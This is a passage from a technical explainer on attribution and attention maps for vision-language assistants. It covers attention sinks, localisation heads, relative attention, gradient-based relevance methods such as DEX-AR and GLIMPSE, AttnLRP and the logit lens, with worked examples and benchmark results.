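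The spikes appear in layer 2 and last until the final layer. The components that spike depend on the underlying language model (in Qwen2-VL-7B they are 458 and 2570), so anyone applying the score to another assistant has to find the right components first. Deleting the background from the map is no substitute for the score, because nearly a tenth of the sinks in photographs from Pascal VOC were on objects. The other 90.5 per cent were on background, but so were 82.9 per cent of all visual tokens.

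To see whether the sinks mattered, Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to them and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens.

They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite even, because they drew the random tokens afresh in every layer and because forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state it did not encounter in training. Information in a sink could also reach the text through other visual tokens that had attended to it. A direct measurement supports the same conclusion, though. A head passes the vector $\alpha_{ij} x_j W_{OV}$ from token $j$ to token $i$, which is the attention weight times a transformed version of the hidden state. This vector was much shorter for sinks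 than for visual tokens in general. With invented numbers, a sink with weight 0.30 and a transformed state of length 0.1 contributes 0.03, while a cake patch with weight 0.08 and a transformed state of length 2 contributes 0.16. An attention map would still show the sink as almost four times as important as the patch.

Kang and colleagues reuse the surplus attention in a method called Visual Attention Redistribution. It first excludes heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention. Of the rest, it keeps those in which visual tokens other than sinks receive at least a minimum share of the image's attention, set between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the task. In these heads, it takes 60 per cent of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks, and distributes it over the other visual tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose sinks hold 0.5 of a head's attention and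 the other visual tokens hold 0.2. The method moves 0.3 to the other visual tokens, so their total rises to 0.5, and the share of a patch that had 0.08 rises to 0.20.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the proportion of captions with at least one hallucinated object from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent and raised the MMVP score from 3.3 to 9.3. Applying it to every head without selection left the model unable to produce usable answers, and the model scored 0 on all three benchmarks tested.

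The redistribution is meant to improve the assistant, and it adds little to a map. It multiplies the attention on every non-sink patch in a head by the same factor, 2.5 in the example, so their relative brightness in that head does not change. Kang and colleagues also suggest dropping the sinks from the map, which gives the same picture without altering the model.

### Keeping the heads that localise objects

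Removing sinks still leaves 1,024 heads with different functions, many of which have little to do with the image. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, the same group (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the average attention over all heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, while a few individual heads reliably covered the object that a phrase described. They call these localisation heads.

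They found them with 1,000 pairs of photograph and phrase from RefCOCO, using the row of the phrase's last token and no annotated boxes. A head had to pass two tests. The total attention it gave the image had to exceed a threshold, 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the attention had to form compact clusters. To measure compactness, they marked the patches above the map's mean, grouped marked patches that touch, and computed the spatial entropy

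$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \log P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the proportion of marked patches in cluster $i$. If 60 marked patches form one cluster, $H$ is 0. Two clusters of 40 and 20 give 0.64, and 60 isolated patches give 4.09. They then counted how often each head was among the ten with the lowest entropy. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 came out on top.

To locate an object in a new picture, the method smooths the maps of the top three heads, adds them up, applies a threshold and draws a box. On the RefCOCO validation set, LLaVA-1.5-7B placed 86.5 per cent of its boxes correctly, meaning that they overlapped the annotated box by at least half. The best earlier method without training reached 65.0 per cent. Shikra-7B, an assistant specially trained to output boxes, reached 87.0 per cent.

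How one chooses the heads matters a great deal. In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full procedure placed 87.2 per cent of boxes correctly. Choosing heads by total image attention alone gave 23.9 per cent, and by compactness alone 31.3 per cent. Sinks are a likely reason for the first failure, because a head can give the image a lot of attention and spend most of it on a sink. Picking the best three heads separately for each picture gave 67.4 per cent, since a compact cluster in one picture may have nothing to do with the phrase. More heads did not help either. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the overlap with annotated outlines rose from 70.3 with one head to 74.2 with three and fell to 65.4 with five. (A separate segmentation model, SAM, drew these outlines from the boxes.)

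All of these figures measure plausibility. Kang and colleagues chose the heads for how well they find an object named in the prompt, so using them for a word the assistant writes is an extrapolation. It is fairly safe for "cake" but less so for "fork", because the selection favoured heads that produce compact clusters, and their map may well show one somewhere on the plate whether or not anything there led to the word.

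The heads can still help explain a mistake. LLaVA-1.5-13B located the wrong object when asked for the third banana from the right, and the map from one of its localisation heads covered both the third and fourth bananas.

### Dividing by the attention under a generic prompt

A different repair keeps all the heads of a layer and cancels whatever the question does not affect. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, run the assistant twice on the same image, once with the user's question $q$ and once with a generic request $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." They average the heads and divide patch by patch:

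$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}.$$

Suppose the user asks which dessert is on the plate. The weights below are invented, and both rows come from the position that predicts the first token of the answer.

| Patch | Attention, user's question | Attention, generic request | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Cake | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Dim corner of the table | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 9 |

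The sink drops from first place to last because its weight is the same for both prompts. Any ratio can give a high score by chance to a patch that gets almost no attention under either prompt, as in the last row of the table, so it is sensible to ignore patches below some minimum weight.

Relative attention also works only when the user's question differs from the generic one. In the running example, the user asked for a description, so the two prompts are nearly the same and the ratio is close to 1 everywhere.

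Zhang and colleagues used the ratio to find out why assistants fail on small details. They took questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA validation set, where they could identify a box around the text that contains the answer. For each layer, they divided the relative attention inside the box by the average over all boxes of the same size. The result was clearly above 1 in most layers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so the assistants attended to the right place even when they misread the text.

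They then cut out the region with the highest relative attention, enlarged it and gave it to the assistant along with the original picture. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8 to 55.2 per cent. On V*, a benchmark of small details in very large images, it rose from 42.4 to 62.3 per cent with the help of a step that processes the image in blocks. These gains are stronger evidence than the attention figures because they show that the region contained information the assistant could use, though not that the original answer depended on that region.

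The choice of layer made little difference here. LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.5 per cent on TextVQA with attention averaged over all layers, slightly more than with the layer that Zhang and colleagues had chosen using a small sample. The procedure took 1.16 seconds on a GPU, about as long as LLaVA-1.5 takes to generate seven answer tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that weights attention by gradients, which avoids the second prompt but requires a backward pass.

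### How attention shifts during an answer

Zhang and colleagues measured attention once, before the first word of the answer. In a longer answer, the balance of attention between image and text changes from word to word. Gupta and colleagues tracked this balance in two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. In their main task, the assistant was given a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in one reply. At each step, they added up the attention to the whole image, the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far separately, and averaged each total over all layers and heads.

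Attention to the image peaked when the assistants produced the fruit's name. It fell when they produced the number, while attention to the puzzle peaked. When Gupta and colleagues asked for the number first, the order of the peaks reversed. Attention to the instruction rose at the switch between the two tasks, and attention to the answer so far grew steadily. In their study of sinks, Kang and colleagues saw a related pattern, with more heads concentrating on the image for "Sub", the first piece of "Subway", than for "in".

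Raw attention weights are misleading here too. The first token of the sequence drew about 0.3 of the attention in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, yet blocking it did no harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore subtract each input part's average attention over all steps and samples, which brings the first token close to 0. The same method could work for single patches, by subtracting each patch's average weight over the other steps of the answer from its weight at the step that predicts "fork". This would cancel the sinks even when the user has asked for a description and the generic prompt is no use.

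The timing of attention affects whether a model answers correctly. In one task, a caption contradicts the photograph, and the model must state a spatial relation as the image shows it and then as the caption gives it. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3 per cent of cases. When Gupta and colleagues amplified attention to the image at the first token of the image's relation and attention to the caption at the first token of the caption's relation, the figure rose to 49.8 per cent. Amplifying attention to the image throughout the answer lowered it to 8.6 per cent.

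### Evidence that takes a detour

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows the main gap in any map made from a single row. At the step that produces the fruit's name, they blocked attention to the image in two ways. Direct blocking stops the predicting position from attending to the image, and total blocking also stops every other token after the image from doing so. If all the visual evidence reached the predicting position directly, both would impair the prediction equally.

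| Assistant | Fruit named correctly, no blocking | Direct blocking | Total blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |

In both 7B models, direct blocking left much of the accuracy intact, and total blocking removed a further 18 points. Some of the evidence had evidently moved into text tokens and reached the predicting position from there. An attention map omits this evidence because it keeps only the columns of the visual tokens. The smaller models don't fit the pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did about equally badly under both kinds of blocking. For LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, direct blocking did more damage because the model more often answered that there was no fruit or named something from the maths puzzle. Even total blocking leaves some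 correct answers, partly because "apple" and "banana" are good guesses.

The image may therefore still have influenced "fork" through earlier words or tokens of the request, even if the map for "fork" is faint. If the visual tokens receive only 0.15 of the predicting position's attention, that total belongs next to the map, for the same reason that the log-likelihood ratio does.

The sinks revealed the other gap, which is that a weight measures how much a head takes from a token but not what the token contains. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head passes on, as Kang and colleagues did for the sinks, partly closes this gap and still needs only a forward pass. However, the length does not show which answer the vector favours, and a long vector may favour "spoon" over "fork".

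Attention maps are still useful. They require only one forward pass, or two with a generic prompt, and with well-chosen heads they can locate a named object about as well as an assistant specially trained for that task. That is accurate enough to find the cake in ten thousand photographs or to choose where to crop. It is also accurate enough to shortlist regions that might have prompted "fork", as long as one then removes those regions and checks whether the word becomes less likely.

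## Weighting attention by gradients and propagating relevance

A gradient shows, at least for small changes, whether "fork" would have become less likely with a smaller attention weight on the rim of the plate. The weight's own value, say 0.3, does not show this. A backward pass from the logit of "fork" gives the rate at which the logit rises with each attention weight in every layer and head. Unlike the weights, these gradients depend on the target, so a pass from the logit of "spoon" gives different ones. A pass from the difference between the two logits gives the gradients for "fork" as opposed to "spoon".

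Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient estimates how far the logit would fall if the weight dropped to zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the weight falls and that the other weights in the row don't change, although they would have to grow to keep the total at 1.

### Keeping the positive part

In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf built a rule on this product that newer methods for assistants still use as a starting point or a comparison. As Shen restates it, one multiplies weights and gradients entry by entry in each head, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

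$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)} \right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{(\ell)} R,$$

where $z$ is the target logit, $H$ the number of heads and $R$ a table of relevance between positions. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, so each position is at first relevant only to itself, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. The map for "fork" is the row of $R$ for the position that predicts it, restricted to the visual tokens.

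Here is one row of one head, with invented numbers.

| Patch | Attention | Gradient | Product | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the picture | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rim of the plate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bare table | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0 |

The corner patch receives most of the attention but has no effect on the logit, as an attention sink should, and the rule removes it. The rule also removes the bare table, which slightly lowered the logit for "fork".

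The update over layers includes evidence that reaches the word indirectly. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of "plate" has a score of 0.2 for the rim, and that in layer 2 the predicting position has a score of 0.1 for the rim and 0.5 for "plate". The rim's total is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Half of this total came through the position of "plate", and a single row of attention weights would omit that half.

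Implementations differ in whether they discard negative values before or after combining the heads, which can change the map. When Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) run Chefer's rule for comparison in *DEX-AR*, they add up the heads first. If a second head had a product of −0.20 for the rim, averaging the positive parts would give 0.075, while adding first would give −0.05, which would be discarded, leaving the patch blank. Scores that two papers report for Chefer's rule may therefore come from different rules.

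### Grad-CAM and LLaVA-CAM

A method can also combine gradients with the hidden states of the visual tokens instead of with the attention weights. Grad-CAM does this for image classifiers, and LLaVA-CAM applies the same approach to LLaVA. Bousselham and colleagues use a version that scores each visual token at a chosen layer by multiplying each component of its hidden state by the corresponding gradient and adding up the positive products.

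Gradients at the output of the last layer can't produce a map, because the logit depends only on the position that predicts the word, and the gradient for every visual token is exactly zero. Any earlier layer gives a map, but the maps may differ between layers. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) used all decoder layers instead of choosing one when they compared the bright areas of the maps with the objects that assistants had to count.

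### DEX-AR

DEX-AR, which Bousselham and colleagues published in March 2026, applies the language model's unembedding matrix after every layer instead of only after the last, a technique called the logit lens. At each layer $\ell$, it uses the hidden state at the predicting position to compute the logit of the word that the assistant wrote. It then computes the gradient of that logit with respect to the layer's attention weights. From each head $h$, it keeps the gradient's row for the predicting position, written $g^{(\ell,h)}$ below.

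Many heads deal mostly with text, so DEX-AR gives each head a weight that compares its largest gradient on an image position with its largest gradient on a text position:

$$w^{(\ell,h)} = \Big( \max_{j \in \text{image}} g^{(\ell,h)}_j - \max_{k \in \text{text}} g^{(\ell,h)}_k \Big)^{+}, \qquad m_j = \sum_{\ell,h} w^{(\ell,h)} \big( g^{(\ell,h)}_j \big)^{+}.$$

A head with maxima of 0.8 for the image and 0.3 for the text has a weight of 0.5, while a head with maxima of 0.4 and 0.9 has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing. Finally, DEX-AR rescales the scores $m_j$ to run from 0 to 1.

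Bousselham and colleagues use the maximum over patches because an average would favour heads that respond to large things such as the sky over heads that respond to small things such as a tennis ball. They report a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a map's brightness inside and outside the annotated objects. For LLaVA-1.5 on PASCAL VOC photographs, weighting heads by the maximum raised this ratio from 1.64 without head weights to 3.64, while weighting by the average lowered it to 1.09.

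The formula leaves out the attention weight, so $m_j$ measures sensitivity, not how much the patch contributed. If the bare table had an attention weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 2, it would be the brightest patch in its head, even though it contributed almost nothing to the head's output.

A second limitation is that DEX-AR cannot trace indirect routes like the one through "plate". It reads each logit straight after the layer it explains, so only the predicting position's own attention can affect that logit. It counts visual evidence that has moved into the text tokens as text, and gives a low weight or none to a head that collects it from there. In the blocking experiments by Gupta and colleagues, this indirect route preserved much of the accuracy of two 7B assistants, so the omission could matter.

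For a whole answer, DEX-AR compares image and text once more. The weight of answer token $t$ is

$$\delta^{t} = \Big( \max_{\ell,h,j} g^{(\ell,h)}_j - \max_{\ell,h,k} g^{(\ell,h)}_k \Big)^{+},$$

with $j$ running over image positions and $k$ over text positions, and the map of the answer is the sum of the token maps multiplied by these weights. In one cluttered photograph, the assistant wrote "suitcase" as two tokens. The map for "suit" highlighted a pile of suitcases, while "case" got no weight because the text already determined it.

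A hallucinated word that follows from its context would get no weight for the same reason. If "cake" had maxima of 0.9 and 0.4, and "fork" had 0.3 and 0.7, their weights would be 0.5 and 0, and the sentence's map would exclude "fork". The separate map for "fork" could still look vivid, so the word's $\delta^t$ should appear next to that map, like the log-likelihood ratio.

### What the DEX-AR tests measured

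Bousselham and colleagues tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 dataset. They replaced up to 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest ranked, and measured the perplexity of a fixed reference answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. They divided the perplexity by its value for the intact picture and took the area under the curve, with a larger area indicating a better map.

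For LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, DEX-AR scored 2.31 and plain attention 2.17. On VQAv2, DEX-AR and Chefer's rule both scored 0.93, and plain attention scored 0.88. A ratio that stayed at 1 would give an area of 0.9, because the curve stops at 90 per cent. DEX-AR's VQAv2 score therefore corresponds to an average rise in the ratio of only about 3 per cent. Plain attention's score is below 0.9, which means that removing the patches it ranked highest made the reference answers slightly more likely. The paper defines the ratio in two ways, one with an extra exponential, so the size of the larger scores is hard to interpret. The reference answer may also differ from the one the assistant would have written.

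For the token weights, they built PascalVOC-QA from the PASCAL VOC annotations. Each answer follows a template, such as "I see a bus as well as a car as well as a person", and every token is labeled as content or filler. The signal-to-noise ratio here compares the attribution to content words with the attribution to filler words.

| Weighting used with LLaVA-1.5-7B | Signal-to-noise ratio | Share on the annotated target |
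|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | 44.96% |
| Heads only | 16.84 | 63.38% |
| Tokens only | 89.29 | 92.50% |
| Heads and tokens | 96.12 | 95.04% |

The rise from 9.16 to 96.12 is the paper's main result, and nearly all of it comes from the token weights. The share is easier to interpret than the ratio, which can grow without limit as the values for filler words approach zero. Neither column shows whether the assistant used the highlighted patches. The templates also name only objects in the photograph, so the test does not show how the weights affect hallucinated words.

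In one of the failures that Bousselham and colleagues publish, the LLaVA map for "train" was brightest on the tracks. In another, the map for "person" from BakLLaVA, a related assistant, highlighted a face-like drawing on a motorcycle instead of the person behind it. The researchers interpret these maps as signs of spurious correlations that the models learned in training. The maps could also be faulty, and only removing the tracks or the drawing from the image would show which explanation is right.

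### GLIMPSE

Like Chefer's rule, Shen's method, GLIMPSE, multiplies attention weights by their gradients and updates relevance layer by layer, but it uses weighted averages instead of plain ones. A head counts for more if its attention falls where the positive gradients are. Replacing the head weights with a plain average lowered agreement with human attention maps modestly, from 1.014 to 0.950.

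The weights of the layers matter far more. Each layer $\ell$ gets a weight

$$\alpha_\ell \propto g_\ell \, e^{0.2 \ell},$$

where $g_\ell$ is the total size of the layer's attention gradients and the exponential favours later layers. The update then adds $\alpha_\ell$ times the layer's relevance table. (As printed, the formula also adds the existing relevance a second time, which halves the influence of each new layer.) Each layer's exponential factor is 1.22 times that of the layer before, so the last 20 layers hold about 98 per cent of the total. GLIMPSE nominally uses every layer, but the early ones have almost no say unless their gradients are very large.

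GLIMPSE weights tokens by probability and relevance to the prompt, so it could give "fork" a high weight even if the text determined the word. DEX-AR would give the word a low weight in that case.

Shen evaluated GLIMPSE with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-HAT, a set of questions about photographs with heat maps of where people looked to answer them. Shen included only open-ended questions with at least three human maps. To score agreement, Shen standardised the assistant's map and averaged it over the 5 per cent of locations where human attention was highest, so a score of 0 means that the map's values there were only average. Chefer's rule scored −0.205 over all layers and 0.591 over the last twelve. GLIMPSE scored 1.014 with the exponential factor and −0.210 without it. Shen compared settings only by their agreement with people and reported those that scored best, so the tuning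 favoured plausibility.

A separate test measured deletion and insertion over the 5, 15 and 30 per cent of patches that each map ranked highest, with a blurred picture as the baseline for insertion. GLIMPSE did better than the other automatic methods. At 30 per cent, it scored 0.617 for deletion and 0.424 for insertion. The human maps scored 0.589 and 0.502, and were also ahead on both measures at the other two levels. Maps made by people who knew nothing about the model therefore predicted its behaviour slightly better than maps computed from its gradients, perhaps because the model mostly used the regions that people use. The result suggests that for ordinary questions a method needs to beat a sensible guess about where to look, and that GLIMPSE had not yet done so.

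### Dividing up the logit

A gradient describes the effect of a small change. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the logit itself among the inputs. It treats the logit of "fork", say 4, as the relevance of the output and passes this amount backwards through the network. Its central principle is conservation, which requires the total to be the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = z.$$

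At the input, the visual tokens might have a total relevance of 0.5 and the text tokens 3.5, which add up to the word's logit of 4. A token can have negative relevance if it counted against the word. Each score can also be read as a share of the logit, so a patch with a relevance of 0.2 accounts for a twentieth of it.

Each kind of operation needs its own rule for passing relevance back. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a set for transformers, the architecture of these language models. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, each input receives a share proportional to what it added to the output:

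$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon} R_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 3 and −2, the output is 6 − 2 = 4. An output relevance of 2 then splits into 3 and −1, which still add up to 2.

An activation function that acts on one number at a time passes its relevance on unchanged. However, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, so the label "LRP" alone does not identify which method was used.

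The softmax that produces the attention weights is harder, because each output depends on all the inputs. With raw scores $x_i$ and attention weights $s_i$, the AttnLRP rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big).$$

For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If all the relevance, 1, is on the first weight, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.76 to a hidden constant term, reasoning that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. Earlier work by Ali and colleagues (2022) stopped the relevance at the softmax to keep conservation strict. Shen describes AttnLRP as doing this too, but that description fits the older method.

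A head then multiplies its attention weights $A$ by the value vectors $V$, which hold the content it moves, to obtain its output $O = AV$. The output depends on both factors, so each gets half of the relevance:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2 O_{jp} + \varepsilon} R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2 O_{jp} + \varepsilon} R_{jp}.$$

If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their values are 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.4. An output relevance of 1 then splits into 0.375 and 0.125 for the two weights and the same amounts for the two values. The half that goes to the values leads back to what the tokens contained. The other half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, which determined where the head attended. Attention maps include neither of these steps.

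Normalisation layers, which rescale a hidden state, pass relevance on unchanged. This is an approximation, as Allouche and Keshet (2026) acknowledge in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, where they apply the rules to LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen assistants. Constant terms and $\varepsilon$ also absorb some relevance, so the scores of the input tokens rarely add up exactly to the logit.

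Relevance can be computed with a single backward pass instead of being passed explicitly from neuron to neuron. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes this efficient method, which changes the gradient formulas of the non-linear, attention and normalisation operations, runs an ordinary backward pass and multiplies each input by its modified gradient. A visual token's score is the sum of these products over its components. Achtibat and colleagues offer a library for this, LXT, which also includes a slower version that follows the mathematics explicitly. According to the library's licence, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

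### Where to stop

Allouche and Keshet stop the propagation at the tokens that enter the language model. On 100 POPE questions about objects present in the photograph, the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B received about 0.10 of the relevance and the text tokens received the rest. Of the visual share, 0.27 fell inside the box around the object. These are not literal shares of the logit, because the scores had first been rescaled to between 0 and 1. Allouche and Keshet mainly wanted to shift relevance towards the image during generation to reduce hallucinations.

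Stopping at the visual tokens shows which of them the language model used, but not where in the picture their content came from, because the vision encoder has already mixed the patches. Propagating relevance back through the connector and the encoder addresses this but adds noise. Achtibat and colleagues found visible noise in vision transformers and none in language models, so for vision transformers they use the γ-rule, a variant of the linear rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Someone who only wants to know which tokens mattered should stop early, but there is more reason to continue if they intend to edit the photograph. The test has to match where the map stops. Removing a visual token tests a map that stops at the tokens, whereas blurring a patch of pixels also changes the tokens around it.

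### Signs of a bad map

Blank maps often come from saturation, in which gradients shrink for words the assistant predicts with high confidence. Saturation affects gradients of both probabilities and log-probabilities. Rescaling can turn the small gradients that remain into speckles, so it helps to check the size of the raw scores first. Bousselham and colleagues avoid saturation by using logits, as does Shen. Logits don't help when the evidence is redundant. If either half of the cake is enough to produce the word "cake", a small change to one half has little effect, so both halves may have small gradients.

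Speckles or a checkerboard pattern can also mean that the gradients are noisy. In a deep network, gradients can fluctuate sharply from layer to layer, a problem called gradient shattering. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are meant to reduce this noise by averaging many gradients, but Achtibat and colleagues report that neither worked well on large transformers. A quick check is to change the photograph's brightness imperceptibly and recompute the map. If the answer token's probability stays the same but the bright patches move, the map is too noisy to use.

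Discarding negative evidence is the easiest fault to miss because the map shows no sign of it. Suppose a glint on the rim contributes 0.5 to the logit of "fork" and the bare table contributes −0.4. A positive-only map shows strong evidence for the fork, although the two regions together add only 0.1. Achtibat and colleagues criticise Chefer's rule for this, and the criticism applies equally to DEX-AR and GLIMPSE. Bousselham and colleagues defend the choice with an ablation in which dropping negative gradients raised the overlap with annotated objects from 31.56 to 36.34 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. This is a gain in plausibility, which one would expect if counter-evidence tends to lie outside the object. For a disputed word, a map that shows positive and negative contributions in different colours is more useful.

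The choice of layers can reverse a result, as it did for Chefer's rule on VQA-HAT. DEX-AR was less sensitive. Using every layer instead of only the last raised its overlap from 33.05 to 36.34 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 22.85 to 23.55 per cent for PaliGemma, another assistant. If a map changes completely when the first half of the layers is dropped, it reflects the weighting scheme more than the photograph. Researchers who publish a map should state which layers they used.

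*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how even a careful LRP map can disagree with the result of removing an input. Even when the relevance scores sum to the logit, deleting a patch with a relevance of 0.2 may not lower the logit by 0.2, because the remaining patches may compensate.

Fused kernels are fast implementations of attention that never store the attention weights. When a program requests the weights from one, it gets nothing back, or the library silently switches to a slower implementation. Checking that the slower implementation still produces the same answer takes one extra run. To compute gradients, the weights must also be part of the computation that leads to the logit. If the program copies them out and the model continues with its own version, the gradient is missing or zero everywhere.

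The other problem is memory. The gradients take up as much space as the attention tables, which for LLaVA-1.5-7B means a second gigabyte at 700 positions. Splitting a photograph into many tiles can produce ten times as many positions, which need a hundred times as much memory. According to LXT's documentation, the memory for AttnLRP grows with the square root of the number of layers, as it does when a program stores only some layers' results and recomputes the rest. DEX-AR can use even less memory, because once a layer's inputs are fixed, its logit depends only on that layer's attention. A program can therefore compute one layer's gradients, add them to the map and free the memory before starting the next layer. Bousselham and colleagues report 0.71 seconds per image for DEX-AR and 6.20 for their version of Chefer's rule.

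## Reading the target word from the states of visual tokens

One can also map "fork" without attention weights or gradients, by applying the "fork" row of the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of the 576 visual tokens and plotting the results. The assistant itself never applies the matrix to these states. This is the same logit lens that DEX-AR applies at the predicting position. A patch is bright if its state resembles one that would predict "fork".

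### The logit lens on an image

For word $t$, layer $\ell$ and visual token $j$, the score is

$$a_j^{(\ell)}(t) = w_t \cdot \text{norm}\big(h_j^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $h_j^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state, $w_t$ is the row for the word, and norm is the model's final normalisation layer, which *VisLens* (2026) includes in its definition of the lens. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a map costs about 2.4 million multiplications on top of an ordinary forward pass. It also works with fused kernels, because it needs no attention weights.

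*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a softmax that turns the logits at each patch into probabilities. These must sum to one, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out that raising the probability of "cat" can lower that of "kitten", so a patch that fits both words may seem a weak match for either.

On the last layer, the plain logits with negative values set to zero form a class activation map (CAM), a method from image classification. Grad-CAM gives the same map there, according to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), because the gradient of a logit with respect to the state that produced it is the row $w_t$. But CAM was designed for classifiers that average their patch features before classifying, so that the class score is the average of the patch scores. An assistant has no such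 averaging step, and the scores on its map don't add up to anything it computes.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) took 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large object and recorded the top-scoring word at each of the object's patches in LLaVA-1.5. In the best layer for each photograph (on average, layer 25.7 of 33), the top word was the object's name at 23.7 per cent of those patches. For Qwen2-VL-2B they report 6.5 per cent, again in the later layers. At other patches the top word was more specific, such as "diam" for the diamond pattern on a sweater, or was in Chinese or Korean. A map of one word's score can show patches that this count misses, since "cake" can score well at a patch where "frosting" comes first.

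The choice of layer matters here too. Readings are worse in early layers. *VisLens* corrects this with a tuned lens, a small trained network that translates an early state into the form the last layer uses. There may be no single best layer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) could read an object's material in early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its colour only in layers near the end.

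Attention sinks are a problem here too, because their hidden states are so long. If the row has length 1, a sink of length 100 at a cosine of 0.05 to the row scores 5, while a cake patch of length 10 at a cosine of 0.3 scores 3. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki therefore plot the cosine. Their cosine maps reached an overlap of 66.2 per cent on RefCOCO, compared with 63.2 per cent for the ordinary lens. The final normalisation should already remove much of the difference in length, so it is worth checking that the program applies it.

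Veikherman and colleagues compare ranks instead. At each patch, they compute the share of competing words, such as the other colours, that rank below the word of interest. A raw score for "fork", for example, means little without the score for "spoon" at the same patch. For colours in LLaVA-1.6-7B, a classifier trained on these shares distinguished an object's actual colours from absent ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the word's highest probability reached 0.79.

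### A readable word may play no part in the answer

The last layer's visual states cannot influence the answer, so their gradients are zero. A map made from these states can at best reflect information that was already present, and perhaps used, in earlier layers.

States in earlier layers can influence the answer only if a later layer uses them. Neo and colleagues read number words, possibly a count of the apples, from the states at background patches in a photograph of apples. When they replaced those visual tokens with an average token, LLaVA's description didn't change. The numbers were still readable at the same positions, which suggests that the language model had produced them by itself.

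Veikherman and colleagues estimate how often an assistant that answers wrongly has evidence for the correct answer in its states. They asked about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs and trained probes, small classifiers on the model's internal values, to detect that evidence. It was present for an estimated 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The lower bounds, which allow for probe errors under an assumption about how the probes behave, are 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. Strengthening attention to the object corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 per cent of the others, which supports distinguishing the two kinds of error. If an assistant calls a red traffic light green, a map for "red" could therefore still be bright on the light.

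A more basic limitation is that in LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and most similar assistants, the image comes before the question and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The states of the visual tokens therefore depend only on the image and the fixed instructions before it. They would be the same if the user had asked about the tablecloth, or if the assistant had never mentioned a fork. One can make a map for "giraffe" from the cake photograph just as easily. The raw map shows where the photograph makes a word readable, but it contains no information about why the assistant wrote that word at that point.

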